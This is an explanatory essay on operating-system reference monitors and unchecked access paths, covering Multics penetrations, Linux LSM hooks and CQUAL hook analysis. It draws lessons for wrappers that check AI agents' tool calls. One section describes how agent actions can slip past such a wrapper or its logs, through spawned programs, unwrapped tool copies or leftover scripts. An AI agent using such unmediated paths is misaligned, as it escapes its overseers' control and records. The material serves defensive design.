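# Unchecked access paths in operating-system reference monitors, and what they show about wrappers around AI agent tools

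## What a reference monitor is and why every access must pass through it

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that decides whether to allow each attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. Security engineers call the party making the attempt the subject and the thing it tries to use the object. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when many people began to share one machine, and it still shapes the Linux kernel. A request can usually reach an object by several routes through the code, called access paths, and the monitor protects the object only if every path includes the check. Developers who put checks around the tools of AI agents face the same problem.

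*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the requirements for a reference monitor. The US Air Force commissioned the study because it needed people with different security clearances to share computers. Guarding the building and the telephone lines does not stop a user with a legitimate account from writing a program to get around the operating system. Anderson proposed checking every reference by a program against a list of what its user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell holds the allowed uses, such as read or write.

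The validation mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson argues that without such analysis and testing, nobody can know that the mechanism works in all cases, so nobody has grounds to certify the system. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs count as part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. An unchecked path therefore enlarges the body of code that everyone has to trust, as well as exposing an object. The hardware and software that implement a monitor in an operating system are usually called the security kernel, though Anderson used the term for the software alone.

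Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day that ran on the HIS 635 computer. The computer had a bounds register, a kind of reference monitor that kept a user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs depended on the operating system for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran in a mode that suspended the bounds check. While it worked for a user, it was in effect an unchecked extension of that user's program. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

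Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (a time-sharing system in use at MIT), turned the demand into a rule that designers should check every access to every object for current authority. Designers often save time by reusing the stored result of an earlier check, but that result is wrong if someone has since withdrawn the user's permission. A year later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the rule complete mediation and extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also explained that violations can last a long time because ordinary users do not try improper paths, so ordinary use gives no sign that one is open.

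Saltzer had a companion rule that the default should be no access. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block a legitimate request, and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in one that lists prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed. A system fails open if an action proceeds when its check is missing or broken, and fails closed if the action stops. A no-access default in the policy does not help when the check is missing, because the code that applies the default never runs.

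### Three questions about one file

Suppose a clerk's program reads a file of salaries that the company meant to keep private. Perhaps the system ran no check before the read. Perhaps it ran the wrong check, such as whether the clerk may list the folder, and then returned the contents of a file in it. Or perhaps it correctly checked whether the clerk may read this file, but allowed the read because an administrator had put the clerk in the wrong group.

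The administrator's error is in the policy, not in mediation. The monitor correctly applied a bad policy, so the problem can be fixed by editing that policy. A missing or wrong check is a fault in the code that calls the monitor, and editing the policy usually won't fix it.

In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) looked for faults in Linux's authorization checks. They distinguish complete mediation, in which some check precedes every controlled operation (any operation on a protected object that must be checked), from complete authorization, in which the checks include all those the operation requires. Searching for missing checks requires a list of controlled operations. Searching for wrong checks also requires knowing which checks each operation needs, and Zhang and colleagues found that information harder to obtain.

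### Hooks in the Linux kernel

Linux Security Modules (LSM) is the framework the Linux kernel uses to apply an added security policy. Before LSM, projects that wanted stricter access control than standard Linux offered had to patch the kernel or intercept system calls, the requests programs make for the kernel's services. The US National Security Agency showed kernel developers its own version, Security-Enhanced Linux. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, preferred a general framework that would not tie Linux to one of the competing designs. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework.

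The Linux kernel contains hooks, which are function calls placed just before the kernel would access an internal object such as an open file, a process or a network socket. Each hook calls a function in a separate security module, which contains the policy and checks whether the subject may perform the operation on the object. The module either allows the kernel to proceed or returns an error code, in which case the kernel abandons the operation. In the 2002 design, an administrator could load a module into a running kernel. According to *Linux Security Module Usage* in the kernel's documentation, whoever builds the kernel now selects the modules, and a start-up option can override the default choice.

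Most hooks can only deny requests. If the kernel's own permission rules have already denied a request, the kernel does not call the module. Wright and colleagues chose this design for simplicity, with a limited exception to support Linux's scheme for dividing up the superuser's privileges.

Choosing where to place a hook takes some judgement. The Linux Security Modules (LSM) developers put one in the kernel's existing general function for checking file permissions. That hook alone would have given the path a check, but arguably not the right one, because the function did not receive the name or access settings of a file that a program was about to create. A module called from it could not have evaluated the request properly, so the developers added a more specific hook to the function that makes new directories. Programmers placed the hooks by hand, and by Linux 2.4.16 there were 216 of them,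 calling 153 distinct functions, according to *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards, 2002).

The module runs only when a hook calls it, so it depends entirely on where the hooks are placed. If a path to an object has no hook, no module can enforce even the strictest policy there, though the kernel's older permission rules may still apply. Wright and colleagues acknowledged that coverage of routing tables was limited because consistent hooks would have required invasive changes to the networking code. They also noted that objects that existed before the module started needed special handling, and that the simplest option left them outside the module's control.

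The system call lseek, for example, moves the position in an open file at which a program's next read or write will begin. In the code that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the kernel first uses the number supplied by the program to look up its internal record of the open file, then passes that record to the hook. If the hook returns an error, the function exits without moving the position. Otherwise, it moves the position as requested. Without the hook, lseek would still move positions correctly, so a test of its ordinary behaviour would show no difference, but no security module could refuse the request.

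That hook was later removed. Hellwig (2002), in *[PATCH] remove LSM file_llseek hook* proposed deleting it in October 2002, with the LSM developers' agreement, arguing that other system calls reach any part of a file anyway. For example, pread takes the position as an argument, and mmap maps the file into the program's memory. The Linux kernel's *lsm_hook_defs.h*, which lists the hooks in a recent version, has entries for opening, mapping and locking files but none for lseek.

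Removing the lseek hook looks right. A policy that refused lseek to confine a program to one part of a file would have failed, because the program could have reached the rest in other ways. Moving the position also discloses little until the program reads, and reads have their own hook. A missing hook is therefore a gap only if the operation needs a check. Somebody has to decide which operations do, because that can't be determined from the kernel code.

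### When the object changes after the check

Even when every path has a check, the system may check one file and open another because something changed in between. This is the check-to-use gap, or TOCTTOU, for "time of check to time of use". It can affect any checker that examines a name, since the name may refer to something else by the time the kernel looks it up. LSM hooks run after the kernel has translated names and numbers into its internal records, so the check and the operation can use the same record. This protects against the gap only while the code keeps using that record. Jaeger and colleagues describe a case in Linux 2.4.9 where the kernel looked a file up a second time after checking it.

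### Two ways to look for gaps

Moving the checks into the kernel made them harder to verify. All requests from programs enter through the system-call interface, so when the checks are there, a reviewer knows where to look. Inside the kernel, any function might access a protected structure, and Jaeger and colleagues judged manual verification impractical.

Static analysis examines a program's code for faults without running it. Applied to hooks, it traces the paths from where the code obtains an object to where it operates on that object, and reports any path without a check. It covers paths that rarely run, where a missing check is most likely to survive. It also covers some paths that can never run, so some of its warnings are false positives. Because the analysis tracks variables rather than the objects themselves, it must also detect when the code assigns a different file to a variable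 after the check.

Runtime analysis records what a program does while it runs and examines the record for faults. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, built tools of this kind. The record identifies the actual object in each check and each operation, so matching them is easy. But it contains only what the test workload happened to trigger, and it yields false positives of its own. Anderson had made a related complaint about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into standard commercial systems and into systems that someone had supposedly modified to make them secure. A team that succeeds has revealed a flaw, while a team that fails has left the security of the system unknown. (None of the known teams had yet failed.)

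### The check around an agent's tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, developers put it in a loop with ordinary software. The software sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as functions that read a file or send an email. The model proposes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. A tool wrapper, which is code around the tools, then examines the call and may log it, refuse it, hold it for a person's approval or let it through. If the call goes through, the tool runs and may have an effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a payment or a deleted file. The software adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools.

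The wrapper checks the model's proposed action before the tool runs. In operating-system terms, the agent is the subject, the files and accounts are the objects, and the wrapper combines the hook with the policy. But an LSM hook runs just before the kernel accesses the object, whereas the wrapper examines a description of an action that the tool will carry out later. This difference hardly matters for a tool that returns the time of day, but a tool that runs shell commands can start other programs, which act after the wrapper has finished its check. Anderson's argument about GCOS III also applies here. If nothing checks the tool once it is running, the tool is part of the security apparatus and, like the wrapper, must withstand tampering and complete analysis.

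A log of tool calls cannot by itself show everything an agent did. If a log lists forty calls and none of them deletes a file, the agent requested no deletion through the logged tools. To conclude that the agent deleted nothing, one must also know that no deletion can happen except through a logged call, and that each entry describes what the tool really did. A script left running by an earlier command, or a second copy of the tool that a developer forgot to wrap, could delete a file without adding an entry, even if every existing entry is accurate. Kernel logs have the same limit. Wright and colleagues note that security modules can record the checks they perform, but an operation without a hook triggers no check and so leaves no entry.

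## Multics, 1972–1974: a processor that skipped the access check

Linux programmers place each hook by hand, so they can forget one. The designers of Multics tried to prevent this mistake by having the processor check access every time a program referred to memory. Two US Air Force officers found that the processor sometimes skipped the check.

Karger and Schell (1974) reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* on work they did between March 1972 and June 1973. The Air Force wanted one computer in the Pentagon to serve users with different clearances, and Multics was a candidate. The Air Force had offered to fund security improvements, but Honeywell, the manufacturer, at first declined because it thought Multics was secure enough. Karger and Schell (2002) wrote in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force ran the evaluation to produce evidence that Multics was not secure enough.

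Both men had worked on Multics at MIT, but for this study they used ordinary accounts there. Together they spent less than half of one person's time on it, and they aimed to find one weakness in each of the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They tested their methods on a second Multics machine, at the Rome Air Development Center, before using them at MIT.

### A check in every memory reference

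Multics divided memory into numbered segments, each holding something like a program or a file. Programs had to refer to memory by segment number and position within the segment, and the processor used a table to translate these into a physical address. Each entry in the table, called a segment descriptor word, held the information needed to find the segment and a few bits recording whether the current user could read, write or execute it.

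Those bits came from the segment's access control list, which named the users who could use the segment and how they could use it. When a program first asked for a segment, the supervisor (the core of the operating system) looked for the user on the list and set the bits. The processor then checked every reference against them. If someone changed the list, the supervisor marked the affected descriptor words so that the next reference triggered a new check of the list. This dealt with the stale permissions that Saltzer had warned about.

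*A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) explains that the check belonged in hardware because users could write any machine-language program, and only a check on each reference would constrain every program. The check also added little work, since the processor already had to read the descriptor word to find the segment. Programmers didn't have to add a check to each new code path, because every path to the data went through the same lookup.

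The one large exception was the "master mode" of the Honeywell 645, the computer that ran Multics at the time. In this mode, the processor ran any instruction and ignored the access bits. By convention, only the most privileged part of the supervisor was supposed to use it.

### The subverter

Karger and Schell first worried about random hardware failure, since all of this protection depended on a few circuits. They wrote a program called the subverter, which ran in the background of an ordinary session at MIT and performed one test of the protection hardware every minute. Of the 22 kinds of test, 14 tried instructions reserved for master mode, and others tried to read or write without permission, go past the end of a segment or run illegal instruction codes.

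Over a year, the subverter ran for 1,100 hours and made about 69,000 attempts, with at least 2,100 of each kind. It detected no failure of a security component, which is decent evidence that this machine's parts were reliable. But the work also uncovered an undocumented instruction that seemed harmless and a design error that let a program bypass the access check.

The error involved the execute instruction, which tells the processor to carry out a single instruction stored elsewhere. It could occur when the execute instruction was in one segment, the instruction it pointed to was in a second, and the data to be read or written was in a third. With one particular layout of code and pointers, the processor ignored the access bits for the third segment, so a user with no permission could read or change the data. When the address was supplied slightly differently, the processor checked those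 bits. The third segment still needed a valid descriptor word, so the processor was evidently using the word to find the data but ignoring the permissions stored in it.

Two of the 22 tests attempted a forbidden read or write through a closely related instruction, more than 3,000 times each. Such repetition can catch a worn-out part but not a design error that depends on layout, because a test with the wrong layout will pass however often it runs. It helped that the tests deliberately included complicated, rarely used instruction sequences, which Karger and Schell knew from experience were prone to error. The subverter also checked one word of its own program for unexpected changes, which helped expose the fault. Karger and Schell estimated that identifying it took 60 hours, far longer than any other fault for which they estimated the time.

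Honeywell told Karger and Schell informally that the error came from a field modification, a change that engineers made to the installed machine at MIT and later to the processors at all other sites. Karger and Schell couldn't determine the exact cause because they did not have a complete schematic. If Honeywell was right, the processor had checked these references correctly until the modification, which routine maintenance then spread to every site. They blamed carelessness by the hardware engineers and saw no flaw in the underlying design. The next Multics computer, the Honeywell 6180, did not have this fault.

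### A pointer that led to two places

Multics also ranked code by privilege in eight rings, with the core of the supervisor in ring 0 and ordinary programs further out. A user's program could call a ring 0 routine at certain entry points and pass it pointers to the data it should work on. Ring 0 was allowed to write to many places that the user was not, so a user could pass a pointer to forbidden data and have ring 0 write to it. The access bits alone could not prevent this, so the system also had to check that the caller had permission before the routine ran.

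The 645 had no hardware for rings. The supervisor simulated them by keeping a separate table of descriptor words for each ring, and software called the argument validator checked the caller's pointers. It first copied the list of pointers into ring 0, so that a program on a second processor could not alter the list after the check. It then followed each pointer to its segment and checked in the caller's table whether the caller had the necessary permission.

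So the designers had anticipated one form of the check-to-use gap, the form found in IBM's OS/360. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes how OS/360 read a file's name once to check the password and again to open the file, so a user could change the name in between. Landwehr and colleagues think copying the name into protected memory would probably have fixed the flaw.

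Multics did make a copy, but the validator still failed. The 645 supported a kind of pointer that changed each time it was used. The validator followed the pointer to data that the caller could write. This changed the pointer, so the ring 0 routine then followed it to data that only ring 0 could write. The attack needed no second program or careful timing, because the check itself changed the pointer.

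Landwehr and colleagues put the OS/360 fault under timing but classify this one as incomplete validation. That label is reasonable, since the programmers had overlooked a class of pointers, but the fault was also a check-to-use gap. MIT's repair in February 1973 treated it as incomplete validation by making the validator refuse any pointer that used the special addressing feature. Karger and Schell confirmed the fault on the Rome machine because it still ran the older software. They called MIT's repair "rather brute force". It closed the hole they had found, but the validator and the routine still worked out separately where each pointer led.

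The 6180 put the check in the hardware. In Schroeder and Saltzer's design, each descriptor word also records which rings may read, write or execute the segment, and the processor tracks the ring it is running in. On the 6180, a pointer also carried a ring number, meant to show the least privileged ring that could have influenced it. When ring 0 used a pointer from a user's program, the processor could therefore apply the user's permissions at the moment of use, without an earlier, separate reading of the pointer that might differ from the one used.

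Schroeder and Saltzer's paper proposing this hardware is dated October 1971, five months before the Air Force's evaluation began. That doesn't fit the recollection of Tom Van Vleck, one of the designers of Multics, who says in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the attack led them to propose it.

### Gaps on the new machine

The new hardware check still relied on software to keep the ring numbers accurate. *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974), a memo with restricted circulation, reports that programs built with older versions of the compiler sometimes copied pointers with general-purpose instructions that ignored the ring number. A copied pointer could then carry a more privileged number than it should have, and the processor would check it against the wrong permissions. More than 20% of ring 0 procedures still came from the oldest compiler. The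 memo recommended recompiling them with a recent version, which used the proper instructions.

The move to the 6180 also opened a second route to some of the most powerful routines in Multics, which only administrators were supposed to call. These routines could shut down the system or change the supervisor's data. On the 645, they had two descriptor words in separate tables. One reflected the access control list, and the other worked only for code already in ring 0. After programmers merged the tables for the 6180, ordinary programs could use both descriptor words. A user who was refused when calling the routines in the normal way could still call them through the supervisor's descriptor word.

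Karger and Schell found, confirmed and exploited this fault in under five hours. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by sending an unauthorised message to the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974, and then repaired the fault. Each descriptor word had been fine in its old setting, so someone reviewing either word alone might well have missed the problem.

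Another fault had the opposite effect. During an Air Force analyst's first session on the 6180, the subverter tried to change a word without write permission. The processor signalled the wrong kind of error, which led the software to bring down the whole system. The system had failed closed, but the shutdown interrupted everyone else who was using it.

### Code that ran with the checks off

A decision to make Multics faster caused some of the trouble on the 645. A module called the signaller reported errors such as division by zero to the user's program. It needed an instruction available only in master mode, so under the original rules it belonged in ring 0. Switching rings in software was slow, so the designers moved the signaller into the user's ring but left it in master mode.

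They thought this was safe because a program could enter the signaller only at its first word, where a short guard routine checked the request. But the guard was designed for accidental calls from within ring 0, where callers were mostly trusted. When it rejected a request, it jumped to an error routine using an address that the caller could alter. A deliberately bad request could therefore send the processor somewhere else, still in master mode and with the access checks off. Someone had proposed a special audit of master-mode code outside ring 0, but it never took place.

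The same guard code had a second weakness. It saved its working data at a location given by registers, one of which Multics had originally locked against changes by users. The designers later unlocked that register because the lock made some programming languages hard to implement. This made the guard code unsafe, though it had been correct when written. The designers began to search ring 0 for code that depended on the lock but never finished, and they didn't repair most of the few cases they found until much later. On the 6180, the equivalent of master mode had no effect outside ring 0.

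These faults also undermined the system's records. Multics had an official tool for altering memory, which printed every change on the operator's console. Karger and Schell used the faults to build their own tool, which bypassed that record. They could also replace the stored name that the supervisor compared with access control lists. The supervisor could then make the comparison correctly and grant access to the wrong person, while the list of logged-in users still showed the real name. Maintenance staff checked each file's modification date to detect tampering, but Karger and Schell could reset that date too.

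### What the evaluators concluded

The penetrations took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, by a conservative estimate. Karger and Schell concluded that the design of Multics was sound and considerably better than that of its competitors, but that its builders had implemented it in an ad hoc way. They advised the Air Force not to use it where some users might be hostile, but said that with improvements it could serve a group in which everyone had at least a Secret clearance. Saltzer, who had helped design the system, likewise wrote in his covering letter to the 1974 list that none of the holes found so far was a fundamental design error.

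This verdict fits the execute instruction and the argument validator well, but the signaller less well, because moving it was a deliberate design decision. Karger and Schell thought that master-mode code in the user's ring violated the basic security concept of Multics. The original principles held up better than later decisions made for speed or convenience.

Karger and Schell shared Anderson's doubts about penetration teams and extended them to hardware, warning that "shaking down" a new processor would not find all of its holes. They did not present their own results as a full list either. Their search was neither exhaustive nor systematic, and they had not examined input and output, the management of running programs or the administrative interfaces.

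For the long term, they recommended rebuilding Multics around a security kernel. The segment hardware would ensure that the check always ran and the ring hardware would protect it from tampering, but someone still had to make ring 0 small enough to verify. *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics* (Schroeder, 1975) describes the project that attempted this. The team planned to work from the existing system, shrinking it until an expert could check the kernel by reading it. To decide what belonged in the kernel, they asked which mechanisms let one user's computation affect another's. A mistake in code that works only on one user's private data can harm that user, but other users can't exploit it.

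In August 1976, before the project was finished, the Air Force command responsible for it ordered an end to all of the service's computer security work. Nobody restructured Multics around a kernel, but Honeywell added smaller improvements to the standard product, and in 1985 the system earned a B2 rating from the US government's computer security centre.

In 2002, Karger and Schell thought that the individual flaws mattered less than their demonstration that an attacker could plant code in the system. They had put a disarmed back door in the 6180 software at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly distributed it to sites including the Pentagon. Although their report hinted at the back door, it stayed hidden until about a year after publication, when an audit at a General Motors site found it because it returned an odd error code. (Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180,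 which appears to be a mistake.) Testing is especially unlikely to find such code, because an attacker can make it respond only to a secret key that no tester would think to try.

The Multics ring 0 supervisor of 1973 took up about 628K bytes, which people then considered very large. By one estimate, the Security-Enhanced Linux module and its example policy came to 1,767K bytes in 2002, not counting the rest of the Linux kernel. The comparison is rough because a policy is not the same thing as a supervisor, but it suggests how far mainstream systems had moved from something one person could read and verify.

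### Input and output in VM/370

In 1976, Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips published a penetration study of another system, IBM's VM/370, which gave each user a simulated computer that could run its own operating system. Landwehr and colleagues describe three flaws from the study, all in the handling of input and output.

The main processor protected each page of memory with a key, and an ordinary program could write only to pages whose key matched its own. Separate small computers called channels moved data to and from disks and tapes. They ran their own programs and had unrestricted access to main memory, with no key check. Any limit on what a channel could access had to be part of its program, so VM/370 had to analyse and translate the channel programs that its users' operating systems supplied.

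One flaw in VM/370 came from its support for some older OS/360 routines, which used channel programs that rewrote themselves as they ran. To support them, VM/370 let the channel read some of its commands directly from the user's memory, where the user could still change them and so overwrite parts of VM/370.

In another case, VM/370 analysed the channel program incorrectly. Commands varied in length, and the analysis assumed that each word always had the same meaning. But a program could jump back into the middle of an earlier command, making the channel interpret the same words differently. As with the Multics validator, the check and the operation started from the same data and reached different results, though this time the data did not change. The remaining flaw involved an oversight in checking a status code while the processor and a channel ran at the same time, but the 1976 study gave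 few details.

Landwehr and colleagues were unsure how to classify the first two. Letting channels run commands from the user's memory may have been a conscious trade of security for speed and compatibility. For the misread programs, better analysis might have restricted which commands VM/370 accepted, much as MIT had restricted pointers. But no analysis can determine for every channel program whether it will stop, and a program that never stopped could deny service to other users. They therefore thought this could also be called a design flaw.

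## Linux 2.4.9: using type checking to find unchecked operations

The Multics kernel project had hoped to shrink ring 0 until an expert could verify it by reading the code. That was not an option for Linux, so Zhang and colleagues at IBM's Watson research centre tried to check the code with a program instead. They studied Linux 2.4.9 with the LSM patch of 4 September 2001, when the hooks were still an add-on that their developers hoped to merge into the main kernel.

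To find a missing hook, an analysis only has to determine whether a hook has checked the file a variable refers to, and whether the variable still refers to that file afterwards. It doesn't have to determine which file it is. A type checker can do this, because whether a variable has been checked is a yes-or-no fact. The researchers had first thought they would need an elaborate tool that could follow data through the whole kernel, but the tools of that kind were either unavailable to the public, unable to handle the kernel's code or too complicated to adapt.

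They chose CQUAL, which lets programmers add their own labels to the types in C, the language of the Linux kernel. Other researchers had already used it to find a different kind of security fault in C programs. It was simple, freely available and based on a formal theory.

### What the analysis had to show

Zhang and colleagues set out to verify complete mediation (some hook runs on an object before every controlled operation on it) and complete authorization (those hooks include every one the operation requires). They took the lists of required permissions from their group's earlier runtime study of the same hooks.

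They did not try to cover every structure in the kernel. They picked twelve types of record, which they called controlled data types:

| Area | Controlled data types |
|---|---|
| Files | open files, inodes (records of the files themselves), superblocks (records of whole file systems) |
| Running code | tasks (running programs), kernel modules |
| Networking | network devices, sockets, skbuffs (buffers that hold packets) |
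| Communication between programs | messages, message queues, semaphores (which programs use to take turns), shared memory |

The tool treats any read or write of a field in one of these records as a controlled operation. A program can find these operations, which is a big advantage in a kernel this size. But the definition is broad enough to cover both changing a file's owner and adding one to a count of how many parts of the kernel are using the file.

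Zhang and colleagues also assumed that user programs can reach everything else in the kernel that needs protection only through these records and some global variables. They accepted that a bug might let a program bypass them, and left it to others to check for such bugs.

### Checked and unchecked

C already has a few such labels, including "const". The compiler flags any line that changes a variable marked "const". Zhang and colleagues defined two new labels, "checked" for an object that has passed a hook and "unchecked" for one that has not.

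They then made checked a subtype of unchecked, written checked < unchecked. Code can therefore use a checked object wherever an unchecked one would do, since an extra check does no harm. But it is a type error to pass an unchecked object, such as a file, to a function that requires a checked one.

Here is a simplified example, in which the dollar signs mark CQUAL's labels:

```c
void write_data(struct file * $checked f);

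void store(struct file * f)
{
    write_data(f);
}

void save(int number)
{
    struct file * $unchecked f = find_file(number);
    if (hook_refuses(f))
        return;
    struct file * $checked g = (struct file * $checked) f;
    store(g);
}

void quick_save(int number)
{
    struct file * $unchecked f = find_file(number);
    store(f);
}
```

The function write_data changes the file, so it requires a file labeled checked. Both save and quick_save start by looking up a file, which is initially labeled unchecked. In save, the hook runs next, and if it allows the operation, the code assigns the file to a new variable, g, labeled checked. The quick_save function mistakenly omits the hook.

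Neither function calls write_data directly. They go through store, whose parameter has no label, and CQUAL has to infer one from how the program uses it. Writing ≤ for "is the same as, or a subtype of", the call from quick_save gives

unchecked ≤ store's f ≤ checked

Because quick_save passes an unchecked file to store, unchecked ≤ store's f. Because store passes that file on to write_data, which requires a checked file, store's f ≤ checked. Together these constraints would make unchecked a subtype of checked, which contradicts the subtyping rule, so CQUAL reports a type error. The call from save gives checked ≤ store's f ≤ checked, which is consistent with the rule.

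The same reasoning works through any number of intermediate functions. CQUAL can find the fault without running quick_save, and it can print the chain of inferences so a developer can see where the unchecked file came from and which function required a check.

### Labelling a kernel

Linux had too many variables and operations to label by hand. Zhang and colleagues modified GCC, the compiler that builds the kernel, to list the position of every local variable with a controlled type and every controlled operation. Scripts then labelled each of these variables as initially unchecked and each function parameter used in a controlled operation as checked. CQUAL inferred the labels for other parameters, except in a few function declarations in two header files, which the researchers labelled themselves.

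The hooks were harder to handle because this version of CQUAL ignored the order of statements. It gave each variable one label for its whole scope, usually the whole function, so a variable could not change from unchecked to checked when the hook approved it. This is why the example needs both f and g. After each hook, a script declared a new checked variable and replaced the old name with the new one on all the lines below.

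Lines below the hook in the source do not always run after it, though. If the hook sits inside an "if" statement, the program may skip it and still reach the code below. If it sits in a loop, the program may jump back above it. So the replacement is safe only if no path goes around the hook and no path leads from below it back to above it. Zhang and colleagues added code to GCC to test both conditions. The vast majority of hooks met them, and the researchers handled the rest by hand.

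The analysis needed a separate test for operations in the same function as the hook, because the labels on parameters only catch errors when one function calls another. The new variables made this fairly easy, since the tool could warn whenever a controlled operation in such a function used a local variable other than the new one.

Part of the proof thus lay outside CQUAL, as Fraser, Petroni and Arbaugh (2006) noted in *Applying Flow-sensitive CQUAL to Verify MINIX Authorization Check Placement*. They used a later version of CQUAL that did follow the order of statements, so a variable's label could change after a check. Their analysis of about 25,000 lines of MINIX 3, a small operating system that runs most of its services as separate programs, took less than three seconds.

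Preparing the code took much longer. They added 873 labels automatically but had to place another 198 by hand. In 19 of the 23 services they labelled, neither the check nor the operation had a function of its own. The check might be a bare comparison of two user IDs, which somebody had to read the code to recognise. In 11 of those 19, the two labels were on adjacent lines, so a person could have verified the function just as easily without the tool. In Linux, an LSM hook is always a function call that a script can recognise, so the framework had made checks easier to find as well as easier to add.

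### When one check is not enough

Two labels can show that some hook ran, but not that it was the right one. For complete authorization, Zhang and colleagues gave each kind of check its own label. Suppose an operation on a file requires two checks, C1 and C2. There are then four labels:

```
                unchecked
               /         \
    checked for C1     checked for C2
               \         /
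          checked for C1 and C2
```

Each label is a subtype of the labels it connects to above it, an arrangement called a lattice. A file that has passed both checks can go to any function, including those that require only C1 or only C2. A file that has passed only C1 causes a type error if it reaches a function that requires both, even though a hook ran on it. If the only labels had been "checked" and "unchecked", CQUAL would have accepted that call.

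Deleting a file requires checking that the program has permission to pass through the file's directory, to write to it and to remove a file from it. The function that deletes the file therefore accepts only a directory labelled as checked for all three permissions.

Three kinds of check give eight possible combinations, and each further kind doubles the number. This caused little trouble in practice because, as Jaeger and colleagues reported, an object almost always had only one check and never more than three. Functions that needed an extra check only for some requests were harder to handle. CQUAL puts one requirement on a parameter for the whole function, so somebody had to mark the stricter part by hand, by adding a call to a dummy function that required both checks. As of their 2002 Linux conference paper, Jaeger and colleagues were still writing the scripts to apply the specific requirements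 automatically.

### The 524 type errors

Zhang and colleagues ran the analysis on four parts of the kernel and found 524 path errors. A path error is a distinct chain of calls that passes an unchecked object to a function that requires a checked one. The 524 errors came from 384 variables, because one variable can cause several errors.

| Part of the kernel | Path errors | After removing harmless functions | Variables involved | After removing harmless functions |
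|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 | 57 | 31 |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 | 308 | 55 |
| Communication between programs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 | 384 | 101 |

Networking accounted for more than four-fifths of the path errors. In the networking code, 22% of the controlled variables were involved in an error, compared with 10% in the file system, 9% in memory management and 3% in communication between programs. Most of the errors were false positives, so these figures don't show which parts were more secure.

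Many came from the broad definition of a controlled operation. For example, the function iput lowers an inode's user count and releases the inode when the count reaches zero. The tool required a check because iput changes a field in a controlled record, but this is bookkeeping and involves no permission for a policy to test. The same is true of a function that fills a new inode with zeros.

To find more such functions, Zhang and colleagues listed the functions where the chains of calls ended. Many chains ended in the same few functions, so this list was much shorter than the list of errors. They went through it by hand, told the tool not to require a check for the functions they considered safe, and ran the analysis again. This removed about three-quarters of the errors. Most of the reduction was in networking, which had 358 fewer path errors, while memory management had only four fewer.

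The published list has just 19 safe functions, so the work was modest. But a person had to judge each one safe, and a wrong judgement would hide every missing check on a path to that function. One entry, oom_kill_task, is part of the code that kills a program when the machine runs out of memory. Killing a program is more than bookkeeping, but it is reasonable to say that the kernel needs nobody's permission to do it. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledged that some functions were not obviously safe and should be reviewed again whenever they changed.

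The computation took little time, even on a 667 MHz Pentium III with 128 MB of memory. Building the kernel three times to collect the information took about 30 minutes, inserting the labels took about one minute, and running CQUAL took about ten. The researchers thought one build would be enough, in which case the analysis would add 15 minutes or less to a kernel build that was needed anyway. They also ran the analysis on Linux 2.4.18 after making small changes to the build instructions and two source files.

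Sorting the results took the most work, and Zhang and colleagues named false positives as their main problem. Jaeger and colleagues suggested that experts sort the existing errors once, and that kernel developers then run the analysis with each build and look only at what was new. Developers would need to examine any newly flagged variable and any new path to an old one. They would also need to review changes to a safe function, or to code with labels placed by hand, because those changes might invalidate an earlier judgement.

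This seems a sensible way to use a noisy tool, but it needs a trustworthy starting point. Excluding the safe functions left 126 path errors, and Zhang and colleagues did not publish a verdict on each. They were surprised to find only a couple that were exploitable. According to Jaeger and colleagues, just one of these was new, because the group had built its runtime tool first and had already found others with it. Together, the two tools led the LSM developers to add or revise five hooks.

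Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors into three categories: a check on a different variable from the one used, no check at all, and operations that the kernel starts itself.

### A lock on the wrong file

The new exploitable fault concerned file locks, which programs use to stop each other from changing a file at the same time. A program requests a lock through the system call fcntl and identifies the file by the number the kernel assigned when the program opened it. As with lseek, the kernel looked up its record of the open file and passed that record to the hook. But if the security module approved the request, Linux 2.4.9 gave the function that set the lock the number instead of the record, and that function looked the file up again.

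A program can change which file a file descriptor refers to. If it did so between the two lookups, the security module would approve a lock on one file and the kernel would lock another. OS/360 had a similar flaw because it read a file's name twice. Placing hooks inside the kernel was supposed to prevent such gaps between check and use.

A wrongly granted lock can matter even if the program never reads or changes the file. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that versions of login and su, the programs for logging in and switching accounts, both try to lock the file that records who is logged in. Any user can read that file, but a policy might well forbid most users from locking it.

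Linux without LSM did not have this fault, because the kernel's own permission check for locks ran after the second lookup and so applied to the right file. The LSM hook ran before that lookup, and no other hook protected the operation. In January 2002 Edwards posted a patch that added a hook for locking, and later kernels included the fix.

CQUAL caught the fault because the second lookup put the file into a new variable, which started as unchecked like any other, and no hook followed to check it. The two variables nearly always referred to the same file, since ordinary programs have no reason to reassign a file's number in the middle of a request. This did not affect CQUAL's analysis, but it would have hidden the fault from a runtime test.

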